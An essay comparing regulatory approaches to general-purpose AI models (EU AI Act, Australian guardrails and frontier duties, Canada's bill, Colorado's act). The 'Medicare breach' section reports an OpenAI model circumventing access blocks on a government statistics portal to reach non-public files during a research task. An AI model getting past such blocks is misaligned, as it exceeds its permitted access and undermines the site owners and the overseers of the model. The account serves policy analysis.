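# Binding Rules for All General-Purpose AI Models, or Regulation by Use and Risk Tier

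## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a trained program that can do many tasks and that many companies can build into different products. The same model can draft a letter, correct a student's French and find a fault in software, without anyone having to choose its purpose beforehand. This makes it an odd thing to regulate, because most safety law starts from a product with a specific purpose, such as a ladder or a heart monitor.

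Governments disagree about where the legal duties should fall. Some would bind every general-purpose model, arguing that any of them might help someone make a weapon. Others would regulate only what people do with the models, and there are positions in between. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) traces "general-purpose AI" as a regulatory concept to the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy* that American state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 of them.

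### Models, systems and the companies behind them

A model is the product of training. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the architecture that determines how those numbers turn an input into an output. A system is what people use. It combines one or more models with an interface, settings, standing instructions and perhaps a database to search. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) proposed roughly these definitions in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, after reviewing policy documents and academic papers and finding 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model".

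Sun and colleagues count a component as part of the model if it consists of trained parameters. That includes the weights and any adapter, a small extra set of weights trained later to adjust the original. The standing instructions that tell a chatbot how to behave (the system prompt) are not part of the model, nor is a database the chatbot draws on. Filters that screen questions and answers are harder to classify. Sun and colleagues allow at one point that a filter with trained parameters may count as part of a model, but elsewhere they class filters as system components. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists filters among the suitable safeguards, so the drafters of a law that binds "the model" need to decide whether it covers them.

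A Shanghai court had to consider the boundary between model and system in September 2025, when it convicted the two developers of a chatbot app called AlienChat of producing obscene material for profit. The app ran on another company's language model. The defendants argued that the model could already write sexual text and that they had merely exposed this ability. The court considered what they had added, including changes to the system prompt and safety settings, and held them responsible. Under the definitions of Sun and colleagues, the developers had changed the system but not the model.

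The organisation that trains a model is its developer. The organisation that puts an AI system to work for a particular purpose, such as a hospital or an employer, is a deployer. Between them there is often a vendor, which builds and sells a product based on someone else's model. EU law uses "provider" for both the developer of a model and the vendor of a system. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, "deployer" excludes anyone using AI in a personal, non-professional activity. One company can fill several roles, as OpenAI does when it trains a model and runs ChatGPT on it. The chain is also more complicated in practice. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, points out that models now build on each other's outputs and that a single product may combine several models and services.

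### What is it for?

Product-safety law, the tradition behind much of the EU's AI Act, works from a product's intended purpose. The manufacturer states what the product is for and must make it safe for that use and for foreseeable misuse, such as standing on the top rung of a ladder. The AI Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as set out in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and that a system qualifies as high-risk either through its role in a regulated product or because its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice.

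A system with no single purpose can be read as intended for nothing in particular, which puts it in no category, or for everything, which puts it in all the heavily regulated ones. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, described classifying such systems as "trying to fit a square peg into a round hole". Draft guidelines from the European Commission lean towards the second reading. As *Regulating AI Agents* describes them, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, the contracts and the terms of service. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reported that some providers were already writing such exclusions into their acceptable-use policies. These exclusions may therefore decide whether a company carries a heavy set of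 duties. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) also criticises the definition of foreseeable misuse for depending on an intended purpose without settling whether the provider, the deployer or some third party determines that purpose.

Rules that start from the model instead have a different problem. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that the many applications of a general-purpose model share no purpose, so a rule can only be based on technical features like size and computing power, which don't correspond to any particular application that anyone is worried about.

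### The four harms

Most of the pressure for rules on models comes from a short list of harms: chemical weapons, biological weapons, cyber attacks and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which includes AI-generated images where the law covers them. These differ from the harms that use-based laws usually address. When a bank's scoring tool treats applicants unfairly, a regulator can find the bank, which bought the tool to score applicants. With weapons, hacking and abuse images, the wrongdoer is usually a user who is breaking both the criminal law and the terms of service, and no deployer declares nerve agent synthesis as its chatbot's intended purpose. There are exceptions, such as apps built and sold to make abuse images, and the idea of intended purpose works well enough for those.

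The four harms also differ from one another. Curl and Rozenshtein distinguish harms by how much context is needed to recognise them. CSAM is harmful in any context. But the same detailed discussion of virology could help a weapon-maker or a vaccine researcher, and finding a software flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to exploit it or repair it. While a cyber attack may happen entirely on a computer, someone who gets an answer about chemical or biological weapons from a chatbot must still buy and handle materials. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore count online marketplaces among the places where the law could intervene.

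Because of these differences, a flat ban is conceivable for CSAM but not for virology. The EU has enacted one in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which prohibits AI systems that generate CSAM, subject to defences in national law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a July summary for companies, gives 2 December 2026 as the start date. Besides systems whose declared purpose is to generate such material, the ban covers any system on the market that lacks adequate safeguards if abuse material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result. The ban applies to systems rather than models.

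### Four answers

The broadest answer is to bind every general-purpose model. Developers then owe duties because of what they have made, whoever uses it later. The Australian government proposed a version of this in 2024. Such a rule still has to define which models are general-purpose. The EU's definition requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for governments, also counts AI that does enough distinct tasks within one field, such as structural biology. Generality and danger overlap, but they are different properties. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines a single-field biology model that could lower the barriers to making a bioweapon, and finds that current EU law does not seem to allow regulators to put it in the class with the strictest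 duties.

Regulation by use and risk tier sorts applications of AI, rather than models, by the harm the law expects from them. It prohibits uses in the top tier, imposes heavy duties on uses such as hiring and lending, and requires little or nothing of those in the bottom tier. The duties fall mainly on vendors and deployers, although legislators can extend them to companies further up the supply chain. Texas's HB 1709, which was under active consideration until March 2025, would have required developers, distributors and all deployers except small businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affects a person's access to jobs, loans or healthcare.

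A narrower approach binds only the most capable models or the largest developers. Legislators usually identify the models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used in training. The EU presumes that models above 10^25 FLOP carry "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used 10^26 FLOP and later added a minimum training cost of $100 million. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan propose dropping model thresholds and binding companies instead, for instance those that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose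 AI.

Finally, a government can do both at once, with one set of duties for models and another for uses. The EU arrived at this arrangement partly by accident. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recounts that the Commission's original proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, and that the Council and the Parliament asked for them later. Both sets of duties can apply to the same company. Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 97*, a developer that builds its own model into its own product must meet the model duties as well as any that apply to the product.

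### Breadth and weight

Arguments about these answers tend to confuse a rule's breadth, meaning how many models, uses or companies it covers, with its weight, meaning how much it requires of them. The requirement might be paperwork (a description of the training data, a published safety plan), testing for dangerous abilities, or a regulator's approval before release.

How many models a rule covers is a separate question from how much it requires, so binding every model need not mean licensing every start-up. A rule could bind every developer but require only a two-page registration form that takes an afternoon, while a rule covering five companies could forbid them to release anything without the state's approval. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately separate the two questions, arguing for a particular trigger but saying that it is compatible with requirements from mild to strict. SB 1047 was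 narrow and moderately demanding: it required safety plans and reasonable care, but no licence. HB 1709 was very broad, and its requirements consisted of paperwork.

Suppose one critic says that SB 1047 was too broad, because computing gets cheaper and the threshold would eventually have covered ordinary models. Another says that it was too heavy, because it let the attorney general sue for damages. Raising the threshold would satisfy only the first critic. A legislator can also vary the weight within a broad rule, as the EU does by setting lighter duties for general-purpose models and adding further duties for those with systemic risk.

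### One model in four places

A hypothetical company of sixty people trains a mid-sized language model with 3 × 10^24 operations, under a third of the EU's threshold, and publishes the weights. An email provider builds the model into a spam filter. A vendor builds it into a tool that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain buys the tool. The company also runs a public chatbot on the model. A man downloads the weights to his own computer to get help breaking into a hospital's network. The table shows who owes a duty under AI law in each case.

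| Where the model ends up | Every general-purpose model bound | Uses bound by risk tier | Only the most capable models or largest developers bound | Rules for all models and for uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Developer | Almost nobody | Nobody | Developer |
| Hiring tool | Developer | Vendor and supermarket chain | Nobody | Developer, vendor and supermarket chain |
| Public chatbot | Developer | Developer, as operator of the chatbot | Nobody | Developer, in both roles |
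| Download by the would-be hacker | Developer, before the download | Nobody | Nobody | Developer, before the download |

If the law binds every general-purpose model, the developer has one set of duties when it releases the model, whether the model is used in the spam filter or by the supermarket. Depending on how strict the law is, those duties could mean filling in a form or doing a month of testing. The email provider has no duties unless it retrains the model so heavily that it becomes a developer itself. Sun and colleagues note that Commission guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the original training compute, which here would be 10^24 operations. They add that fine-tuning with very little compute can get round a model's safety guardrails. The man who downloaded the model could therefore remove its guardrails using far less compute than the threshold.

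Regulation by use distributes the duties very differently. In the EU, the spam filter falls outside the listed categories, and its maker has little to do beyond supporting its staff's understanding of AI. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, so from 2 December 2027 the vendor will have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation and quality management, and the supermarket chain will have duties as the deployer. The developer is involved only as the vendor's supplier. Under the EU's amended text, it must agree in writing what information and technical access the vendor will get, and the exemption for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. The chatbot is subject to transparency duties, which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists among the provisions due from 2 August 2026. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, it may also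 count as high-risk if the developer's terms do not exclude uses like hiring. The man at home is not a deployer, because his activity is personal, but the ordinary criminal law against hacking applies to him. A criminal gang working for profit might fit the definition of a deployer, though it presumably would not comply.

A rule for the most capable models would not cover this model. A rule for the largest developers would not cover it either, but only because the company is small. If a firm spending over $1 billion a year had trained the same model, the trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan sketch would cover the firm, and the regulator could ask how it tests and guards everything it makes, including this model.

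Where a government combines the two kinds of rule, the outcome depends on which models the model rules cover. In the EU they cover general-purpose models of this size, so the developer has some duties in all four places and a second set for its chatbot, while the vendor and the supermarket chain have their own duties for hiring. If the model rules covered only frontier models, the developer would be responsible for its chatbot and little else. A duty on the developer can affect the man who downloaded the model only through what the developer did before publishing the weights, and only if the safeguard still works on a copy that he is free to alter.

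## The case for binding every general-purpose model

AI law can reach the man who downloads a model only through its developer, before the weights go online, and the case for binding every general-purpose model starts from this problem of timing. It has four steps:

1. Nobody can list in advance everything that people will do with a general-purpose model.
2. Some of the things they might do would cause catastrophic or irreversible harm.
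3. A duty that begins only when somebody has identified a use may begin after the harm.
4. The duty must therefore attach to the model itself, and to every such model, whatever its eventual use.

The Australian government made a version of this argument in September 2024, dropped it fifteen months later, and in November 2026 proposed a plan that covered only frontier companies.

### From some models to every model

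It is hard to dispute the argument's first step, that training fixes what a model can do and every system built on the model inherits those abilities. As *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* points out, no single application reveals them all. A supermarket that checks its hiring tool may learn that the tool favours men, but it won't learn whether the underlying model can write malware, because it has no reason to test for that.

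Weapons, hacking and abuse images are foreseeable harms. Governments have worried about them for years, and a legislator could already write all of them into a statute. But nobody can predict which user will attempt them, or through which product. For these harms, the case for binding every general-purpose model doesn't depend on unforeseen uses, only on the fact that no deployer declares them as intended uses.

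A law that lists regulated uses will miss harms that nobody has thought of yet, but a developer can't test for them either. The developer can only watch how people use the model, report what goes wrong and withdraw the model if necessary, and it can't withdraw weights that it has already published.

For the second and third steps, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024), in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, gave weaponisation as an example of catastrophic harm and warned that by the time anyone can foresee a harm "it may be too late to apply preventative measures". It pointed to medicines, chemicals and food safety, where regulators take precautions before the science is settled, and contrasted this with leaving people to sue afterwards, which is slow and often expensive. The comparison with medicines is imperfect because a medicine has a stated purpose, and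 its manufacturer can test in a trial whether it is safe for that purpose.

The weak point is the step from some models to every model. If the largest models could help someone make a nerve agent, it doesn't follow that a small model for summarising meetings could. The case for binding every model also depends on the premise that nobody can tell the dangerous models from the rest without examining them. This is probably true of many models, and it justifies a duty to examine them, but not taking the same precautions with a model that its developer has examined and found harmless as with a dangerous one.

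Another argument for breadth, which doesn't depend on foresight, is that some harmful models will fall below any size threshold a law sets. The mismatch between size and harm is probably greatest for CSAM. According to the survey of twenty jurisdictions, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, and neither has much to do with how many operations the training took. In this respect, an image model that someone has retrained on a home computer could be far worse than the largest chatbot. For weapons and hacking, the argument depends on how much a small model can help. If only the most capable models can help, a size threshold would miss little of the harm.

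### Australia's proposal of 2024

In January 2024 the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* recognised a need to consider specific duties for "frontier or general-purpose models". It also noted that companies can build models from overseas into Australian products. The September paper then proposed mandatory guardrails for AI with a known or foreseeable high-risk use, such as software that decides whether a job applicant is suitable. It proposed the same for general-purpose models, on the ground that nobody can foresee all their uses.

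The Department of Industry, Science and Resources defined a general-purpose model as one that people can use, or adapt for use, "for a variety of purposes", either directly or inside other systems. It based the wording on Canada's proposed AI law. The definition set no minimum capability, size or computing power. BERT, a 2018 Google language model that runs on an ordinary laptop and that programmers adapt to sort emails or pick out names, would seem to meet it. The draft definition of a developer covered anyone who designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications, so an email provider that tuned a model for its spam filter might have become a developer. The department saw this problem and asked how far a deployer should be able to adapt a model before it counted as a developer.

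The ten guardrails would have required organisations to:

1. set up and publish a process for accountability;
2. identify and reduce risks;
3. protect their AI systems and manage the quality and origin of their data;
4. test models and systems, and monitor the systems in use;
5. make human control or intervention possible;
6. tell people about AI decisions, AI-generated content and when they are dealing with AI;
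7. give affected people a way to challenge outcomes;
8. share information about data, models and systems along the supply chain;
9. keep records that third parties can check;
10. carry out conformity assessments to certify compliance.

Most of these guardrails suit a hiring tool better than a model. A developer that publishes weights can't easily arrange for a rejected applicant to challenge the result, or put a human in charge of a system that somebody else runs. The department accepted that developers and deployers would need to divide the work according to who had the information and the ability to intervene. None of the ten headings mentions weapons, hacking or abuse material, although the paper raises all three as concerns elsewhere. A developer would have had to identify those dangers itself under the second guardrail.

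The department also seems not to have decided which general-purpose models to cover. It limits the second group to "advanced, highly-capable" models in an early passage, but later proposes guardrails for all general-purpose models. In the consultation, it asked whether the guardrails should apply to all of them (Question 6). It also asked how to identify high-risk models, and suggested using the paper's general principles, a compute threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, or the advice of a scientific panel or the government (Question 7). Finally, it asked whether low-risk and high-risk models should have different guardrails (Question 11). A respondent could have accepted everything the government said about unforeseeable uses and still recommended a rule for frontier models only.

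The department reported an "overwhelming view" in submissions to an earlier discussion paper that voluntary ethics principles were no longer enough in high-risk settings. This shows some public support for binding rules, but not necessarily for applying them to every model.

### Canada's bill

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was part of Bill C-27, which the Canadian government introduced in June 2022. The original text regulated "high-impact" systems. In November 2023 the responsible minister proposed amendments that added duties for general-purpose systems. Under these, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarised them, organisations would have had to:

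- take measures concerning their data;
- assess reasonably foreseeable adverse impacts;
- describe the system in plain language;
- test whether their measures against harm worked;
- provide for human oversight.

They would also have needed an accountability framework, with policies on data and risk, and clear roles for staff. The duties would have applied to models of any size. In the Australian department's interpretation, Canada assumed that all general-purpose models were inherently high-risk.

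A duty to assess "reasonably foreseeable" impacts does not fit well with an argument that starts from unforeseeable ones. A legislator could reconcile them by asking developers to assess what a model can do, rather than what people will use it for. A developer can test whether its model gives working instructions for a nerve agent without knowing who might ask or why. That change would make the Canadian duty useful for the four harms, but developers would need expert staff to do technical testing where paperwork had been enough.

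The bill was still in committee when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued in January 2025, which ended all unfinished government bills. Parliament never rejected the idea of binding every general-purpose system, so the bill's fate is poor evidence against the idea. Australia's proposal lost one of the two foreign measures behind it within four months of the paper's publication. The other, the EU's AI Act, puts only light duties on most general-purpose models.

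### Why Australia dropped the guardrails

In an August 2025 interim report on data and digital technology, the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent economic adviser, urged the government to pause work on the mandatory guardrails until it had checked where existing laws fell short. The Commission also recommended treating AI-specific regulation as a last resort.

This objection is serious for hiring and lending, because discrimination law and credit law already apply to employers and banks, whatever software they use. It is less convincing for weapons. Criminal law already forbids making a nerve agent, so reviewers who look for forbidden acts will find no gap there. The gap the department described in 2024 was in the training of models, where regulators had few ways to learn what developers had done. Reviewers of existing law could have found that gap only if they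 looked at developers as well as the people who use AI.

The National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the guardrails. Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* quotes the government's promise to monitor how companies build and use AI and to "respond to challenges as they arise". That approach is nearly the opposite of the argument's third step. The government promised $29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute, which would have no enforcement powers. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the institute would test models, share what it learned about their risks and advise existing regulators.

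The practical loss was perhaps smaller than it sounds. *Three questions to ask before you trust an AI safety claim*, a post by a security practitioner, notes that nine of the ten guardrails were identical to those in an existing voluntary standard. The exception was the conformity assessment. A company that followed the voluntary standard would have had to add little except the certificate, though companies that ignored it could now continue to do so.

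### The Medicare breach

Australia turned back towards binding rules in July 2026. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* describes a new office, set up on 15 July to design and legislate national AI standards, including requirements for the energy and water use of large data centres and protection for copyright. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* called the move a reversal of the country's earlier direction. The government did not yet know that an OpenAI model had broken into one of its websites a month before.

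EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) relates the government's account of what the model did on 18 June. While researching public spending on medicines, the model got round blocks on the portal of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures on Australia's universal health insurance scheme, and reached files that were not public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model obtained no personal details. His deputy, Richard Marles, said the data were aggregated and had since become public.

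OpenAI told the government three months later, in an email to a generic public inbox, according to Jacqueline So's *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (2026). Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable". Marles used the same words about the delay and the intrusion but described the effect on government systems as minor, according to Lexie White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

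The breach supports the argument from unforeseeable use, though the task was harmless and the trouble came from how the model carried it out. Looking up health statistics is not on anyone's list of high-risk applications, and a law that sorts AI by purpose would probably have put it in the bottom tier.

There may not have been a deployer in the ordinary sense either. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that new monitoring lets staff stop training if a model accesses the internet in a way it shouldn't, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). This suggests that the breach happened during training. If so, even a rule that applied to the model from its release would have come too late.

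The breach doesn't show that rules should bind every general-purpose model. The model belonged to one of the largest AI companies in the world, so a rule confined to such companies would have covered it. The breach provided no evidence about a start-up of sixty people.

### Six duties for frontier companies

The plan that Albanese announced on 10 November 2026 follows the breach closely. So and EconoTimes both list its six duties. Frontier AI companies would have to:

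1. maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
2. identify and reduce serious risks from their models;
3. notify the government quickly of incidents;
4. allow independent evaluation of their models;
5. publish and maintain safety and security frameworks, which set out how they manage risk;
6. comply with updated standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would work with the AI Safety Institute and enforce the duties with "significant" penalties, though the government has not yet named any amounts. The government defines frontier companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models. That definition will need a numerical threshold or a list of names before a borderline company can tell whether the duties apply to it. The duties are to become part of the AI standards legislation, which the government intends to introduce in early 2027, according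 to *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026).

On the same day, the government published a review of the breach and accepted all 18 of its recommendations, which are separate from the six duties. EconoTimes reports that the reviewers wanted the government to consider a deadline for reporting AI safety incidents and examine a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) adds that they raised the possibility of criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. Few oppose mandatory reporting, at least in principle, and Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support it.

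A joint parliamentary committee set up in August ran the inquiry. In an early letter to Albanese in October, the committee proposed placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety. It also wanted security agencies to have early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

Its final report followed in November with more than 40 recommendations, none of which is law. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* lists an AI safety regulator and a permanent parliamentary committee on AI among them. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* mentions conditions on companies that train advanced models in the country. The committee's safety proposals, like the government's, were mostly aimed at frontier companies.

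Australia is adding rules about uses at the same time. Neely explains that from 10 December 2026, organisations under the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect someone. The government has also published a draft bill for a "digital duty of care", which would require AI companies to build in protections against harm. Australia's online safety standards deal separately with abuse material. Neither the frontier duties nor these other rules cover small general-purpose models. The hypothetical company of sixty people would have had to follow ten guardrails under the 2024 proposal, but would have none of the six duties under the 2026 plan.

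### Can anyone define the class?

A rule for every general-purpose model has to define which models are general-purpose. The survey of twenty jurisdictions is the best evidence of how governments have handled this. It includes places that host no frontier developer, such as the EU, and its figures run to 30 July 2026. Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions with monitoring, and incident reporting. But only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI. Definitions appear mostly in guidance and strategy documents, where, according to the survey, precision matters least.

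This could mean that the class is too vague for legislation, or that most governments never tried to regulate it. The survey found that existing regimes carry many of the duties, and that four in five of the responsible bodies have mandates older than general-purpose AI. A financial regulator that extends its reporting rules to AI doesn't need to define a general-purpose model. Prohibitions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. None of the surveyed jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Binding every general-purpose model has therefore hardly been tried, and the survey can't show whether it would fail.

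How a rule defines general-purpose models matters more than whether it defines them. The Australian phrase "a variety of purposes" covers almost every model, including BERT. The EU's "significant generality" excludes more models but invites disputes about those that are versatile within a single field. A regulator could more easily stretch the Australian phrase to cover a biology model such as ESM3, which is an advantage if the concern is bioweapons. The drawback is that it also covers a very large number of small models that raise no concern.

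### Harmless models and weak duties

That number could be very large, because developers have published more than a million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, and many are adaptations of general-purpose models by students, researchers or hobbyists. Under the 2024 draft definitions, many of these people might have needed an accountability process, a complaints procedure and a conformity assessment. Applying ten guardrails to a student's language model would have conflicted with the government's stated aim of letting low-risk AI "flourish unimpeded".

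Defenders of the broad rule can reply that the duties needn't be equal. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources said that guardrails should fit the system's risk profile, with measures proportionate to how severe and how likely each risk is. A graded rule might require every developer to give the regulator a contact address, run a short set of standard tests and report serious incidents. Only developers whose models did badly on the tests, which BERT would pass quickly, would have to do more. Models with published weights would have to be tested without their safeguards, since anyone who downloads them can remove those safeguards.

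Grading moves the threshold inside the class of general-purpose models, where it decides how much a developer owes instead of whether it owes anything. Misclassifying a model then does less harm. If a rule covers frontier models only, the developer of a dangerous model below the line owes nothing, and the regulator may not hear of the model until someone has used it. With a graded rule, the regulator at least knows who made the model and can demand more. This seems to me the most defensible version of the broad position, but anyone who holds it accepts that most general-purpose models need almost no regulation, which is close to what supporters of a threshold say.

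Another objection is that duties that apply to everyone end up weak. A legislature that writes one set of rules for OpenAI and for a start-up will be tempted to ask only what the start-up can manage. The two Australian lists give this objection some support. The ten guardrails of 2024 are general good practice, and nine of them were already in a voluntary standard. The six duties of 2026 include independent evaluation and rapid notice of incidents, neither of which is a separate guardrail in the 2024 list. But the government wrote the second list two years later and after a breach, so its narrower scope may not explain why it is more demanding. A graded rule also avoids the problem in principle, provided that the legislature includes stricter duties in the upper grades.

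Regulating developers abroad is harder. Australia has no frontier developer, and the department acknowledged in 2024 that most highly capable models come from overseas. The government can't license foreign frontier developers, but it can set conditions for those that want to do business or train models in Australia. Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, argued in November that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, according to So. OpenAI has customers in Australia and sends its executives to answer questions in Canberra. A small foreign developer that publishes weights on a website may have no staff, sales or assets in Australia, and could ignore the registration form without much risk. Extending a frontier rule to every model would add developers like this one.

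## The case for regulating uses by risk tier

Supporters of use-based rules argue that harm comes from what somebody does with a model in a particular setting, so a rule written for the model alone misses most of what matters. One practical argument for putting the legal duties at the point of use is that regulators can reach the users more easily. A supermarket that uses software to reject job applicants has premises, employees and a reason to respond to a regulator, and it is much easier to find than a small foreign developer with no staff in the country.

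Supporters of risk tiers would ignore a model's size when assigning duties, so the same duties would apply whether a small model or a large one ranks job applicants. The EU's high-risk list takes this approach, as did the law Colorado passed in 2024.

### Why context matters

Three academics and a researcher at Microsoft, which sells AI products, made the fullest version of the argument in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (June 2025). They start with older AI, which developers trained for a single task. Hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening programs all help somebody make a decision about a person, so they raise much the same worries, such as unfair treatment and secrecy, and a legislator can write one set of rules for all of them.

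General-purpose models don't fit this pattern. A company that uses one to write children's stories has to worry about unsuitable or copied material, a law firm about invented facts and leaked client secrets, and a software company about security holes in its code. A rule that covers all these uses can't address the risks specific to each and has to rely on size and computing power instead, so the paper describes rules for models as "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

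The charge of shallowness is fair against a rule that only counts operations, but a rule with a compute threshold can also impose a specific duty, such as testing whether the model helps people make nerve agents.

The paper's criticism of testing is harder to answer. A bank can check a credit model by comparing its predictions with the outcomes of past loans kept out of the training data, and another examiner with the same data can repeat the check. A language model has no single task to check it against, so evaluators measure general abilities like reasoning. Their scores are a poor guide to how the model will perform in a hospital's product after somebody has retrained it and written new instructions for it. The paper faults California's vetoed SB 1047 for this reason, because the bill would have required developers to assess a model's danger before release, without knowing the product,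 the users or the organisation around them. An essay in Fortune (2026) adds that nobody can predict what a system will do with a tool that did not exist when the system was tested. It recommends continuous evaluation in real use instead of a certificate.

This argument is persuasive when the question is whether a model is safe for a hospital, because nobody can judge that without looking at the hospital. It is less persuasive when the question is whether a model can supply a working recipe for a nerve agent, because an evaluator can find that out by testing the model alone. The test doesn't show how many people could follow the recipe, and a test that finds no recipe doesn't prove that the model is harmless. But testing still provides useful evidence that neither the hospital nor the supermarket would ever collect.

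Companies can also find ways around rules based on technical definitions. The paper's example is European rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and obtained commercially useful traits outside the rules, possibly with equal or greater risk. A developer could similarly train a model just below a compute threshold and then improve it with little extra compute. The paper's example of a climate model that crosses a compute threshold is weaker, because the EU applies its threshold only to general-purpose models.

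Companies can also evade rules about uses by writing exclusions into their terms of service, and Colorado's legislators made such exclusions part of the law.

### Hammers and fertiliser

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, makes a historical case for the same position. He wrote it for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and stands to gain if developers have fewer duties. Perault points out that the law punishes people who attack somebody with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers. Legislators likewise did not regulate the protocols that carry web pages and email, and instead held people responsible for how they used them.

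In his view, most harmful conduct is already illegal, whether or not the wrongdoer uses AI. He would spend money on enforcement, such as technical training for prosecutors, and pass new laws only where there is evidence of a risk and the benefits exceed the costs. Tech Policy Press gives American health privacy law as an example of this approach. The statute predates most medical software, yet it governs how today's AI tools handle patients' records because it protects the records whatever tool is used.

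Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2024) quotes, argues that a model's developer cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it, just as the maker of a web browser or word processor cannot. He expects that if the law holds developers liable anyway, only big companies with large legal teams will build general-purpose models. He would instead regulate applications in areas like healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

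The hammer is a convenient example, but ammonium nitrate is also a general-purpose product. It is used in both fertiliser and bombs, and many countries restrict who can buy it without waiting to see what the buyer does. Legislators regulate supply when misuse is harmful enough and punishment afterwards is a poor remedy. Whether a language model is more like the hammer or the fertiliser depends on how much it adds to what a criminal could already do, and history can't settle that. Howard's argument also has a gap, because a developer that can't guarantee good behaviour may still be able to take reasonable care, and a law can require that care.

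### What one country can control

Another argument for regulating uses is that each one happens in a particular country. In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Koonin (2026) distinguishes the use of AI within a country from the worldwide development of more capable models. Koonin, a former under secretary for science in the US Department of Energy, thinks rules for AI in hiring, lending and medical diagnosis are workable and already under way, but that no single country can contain development.

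Koonin compares AI with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium or plutonium and large plants that inspectors can visit. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but a maker may have to order DNA or run trials that leave traces. He considers AI the hardest of the three to detect, because researchers publish the methods, companies rent out the chips, and anyone can copy a file of weights in seconds. From outside, a data centre training a dangerous model looks like one forecasting the weather. Even if governments signed a treaty, they would have strong military and economic reasons to break it. They would also have trouble justifying restraint at home, because the same research could improve cancer diagnosis and crop yields.

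Koonin probably overstates how easy development is. He writes that a determined person needs only a credit card and a cloud account, which may be enough to adapt an existing model but not to train one at the frontier. His conclusion is also narrower than the slogan "regulate use, not development". A government that can't stop foreign laboratories can still put conditions on those within its borders, and Koonin would require frontier laboratories in the United States to document their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to show the documents in confidence to a government body. He opposes requiring approval before release, partly because a laboratory that found supervision intolerable could move abroad or publish its weights.

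### A hiring tool under Colorado's 2024 act

Rules about uses can apply to any of the great many organisations that use AI. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* points out that such rules often reach much further than rules for a few frontier models. Colorado's first AI act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), shows how far they can reach and how much work a risk tier can involve.

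The act covered decisions with a significant effect on a person's access to education, employment, lending, essential government services, healthcare, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI system was high-risk if it made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in making it, meaning that its output helped with the decision and could change the outcome. If a vendor uses someone else's language model to build a tool that scores job applicants from 1 to 100, and a supermarket chain interviews those who score above 70, the tool is plainly in the high-risk tier.

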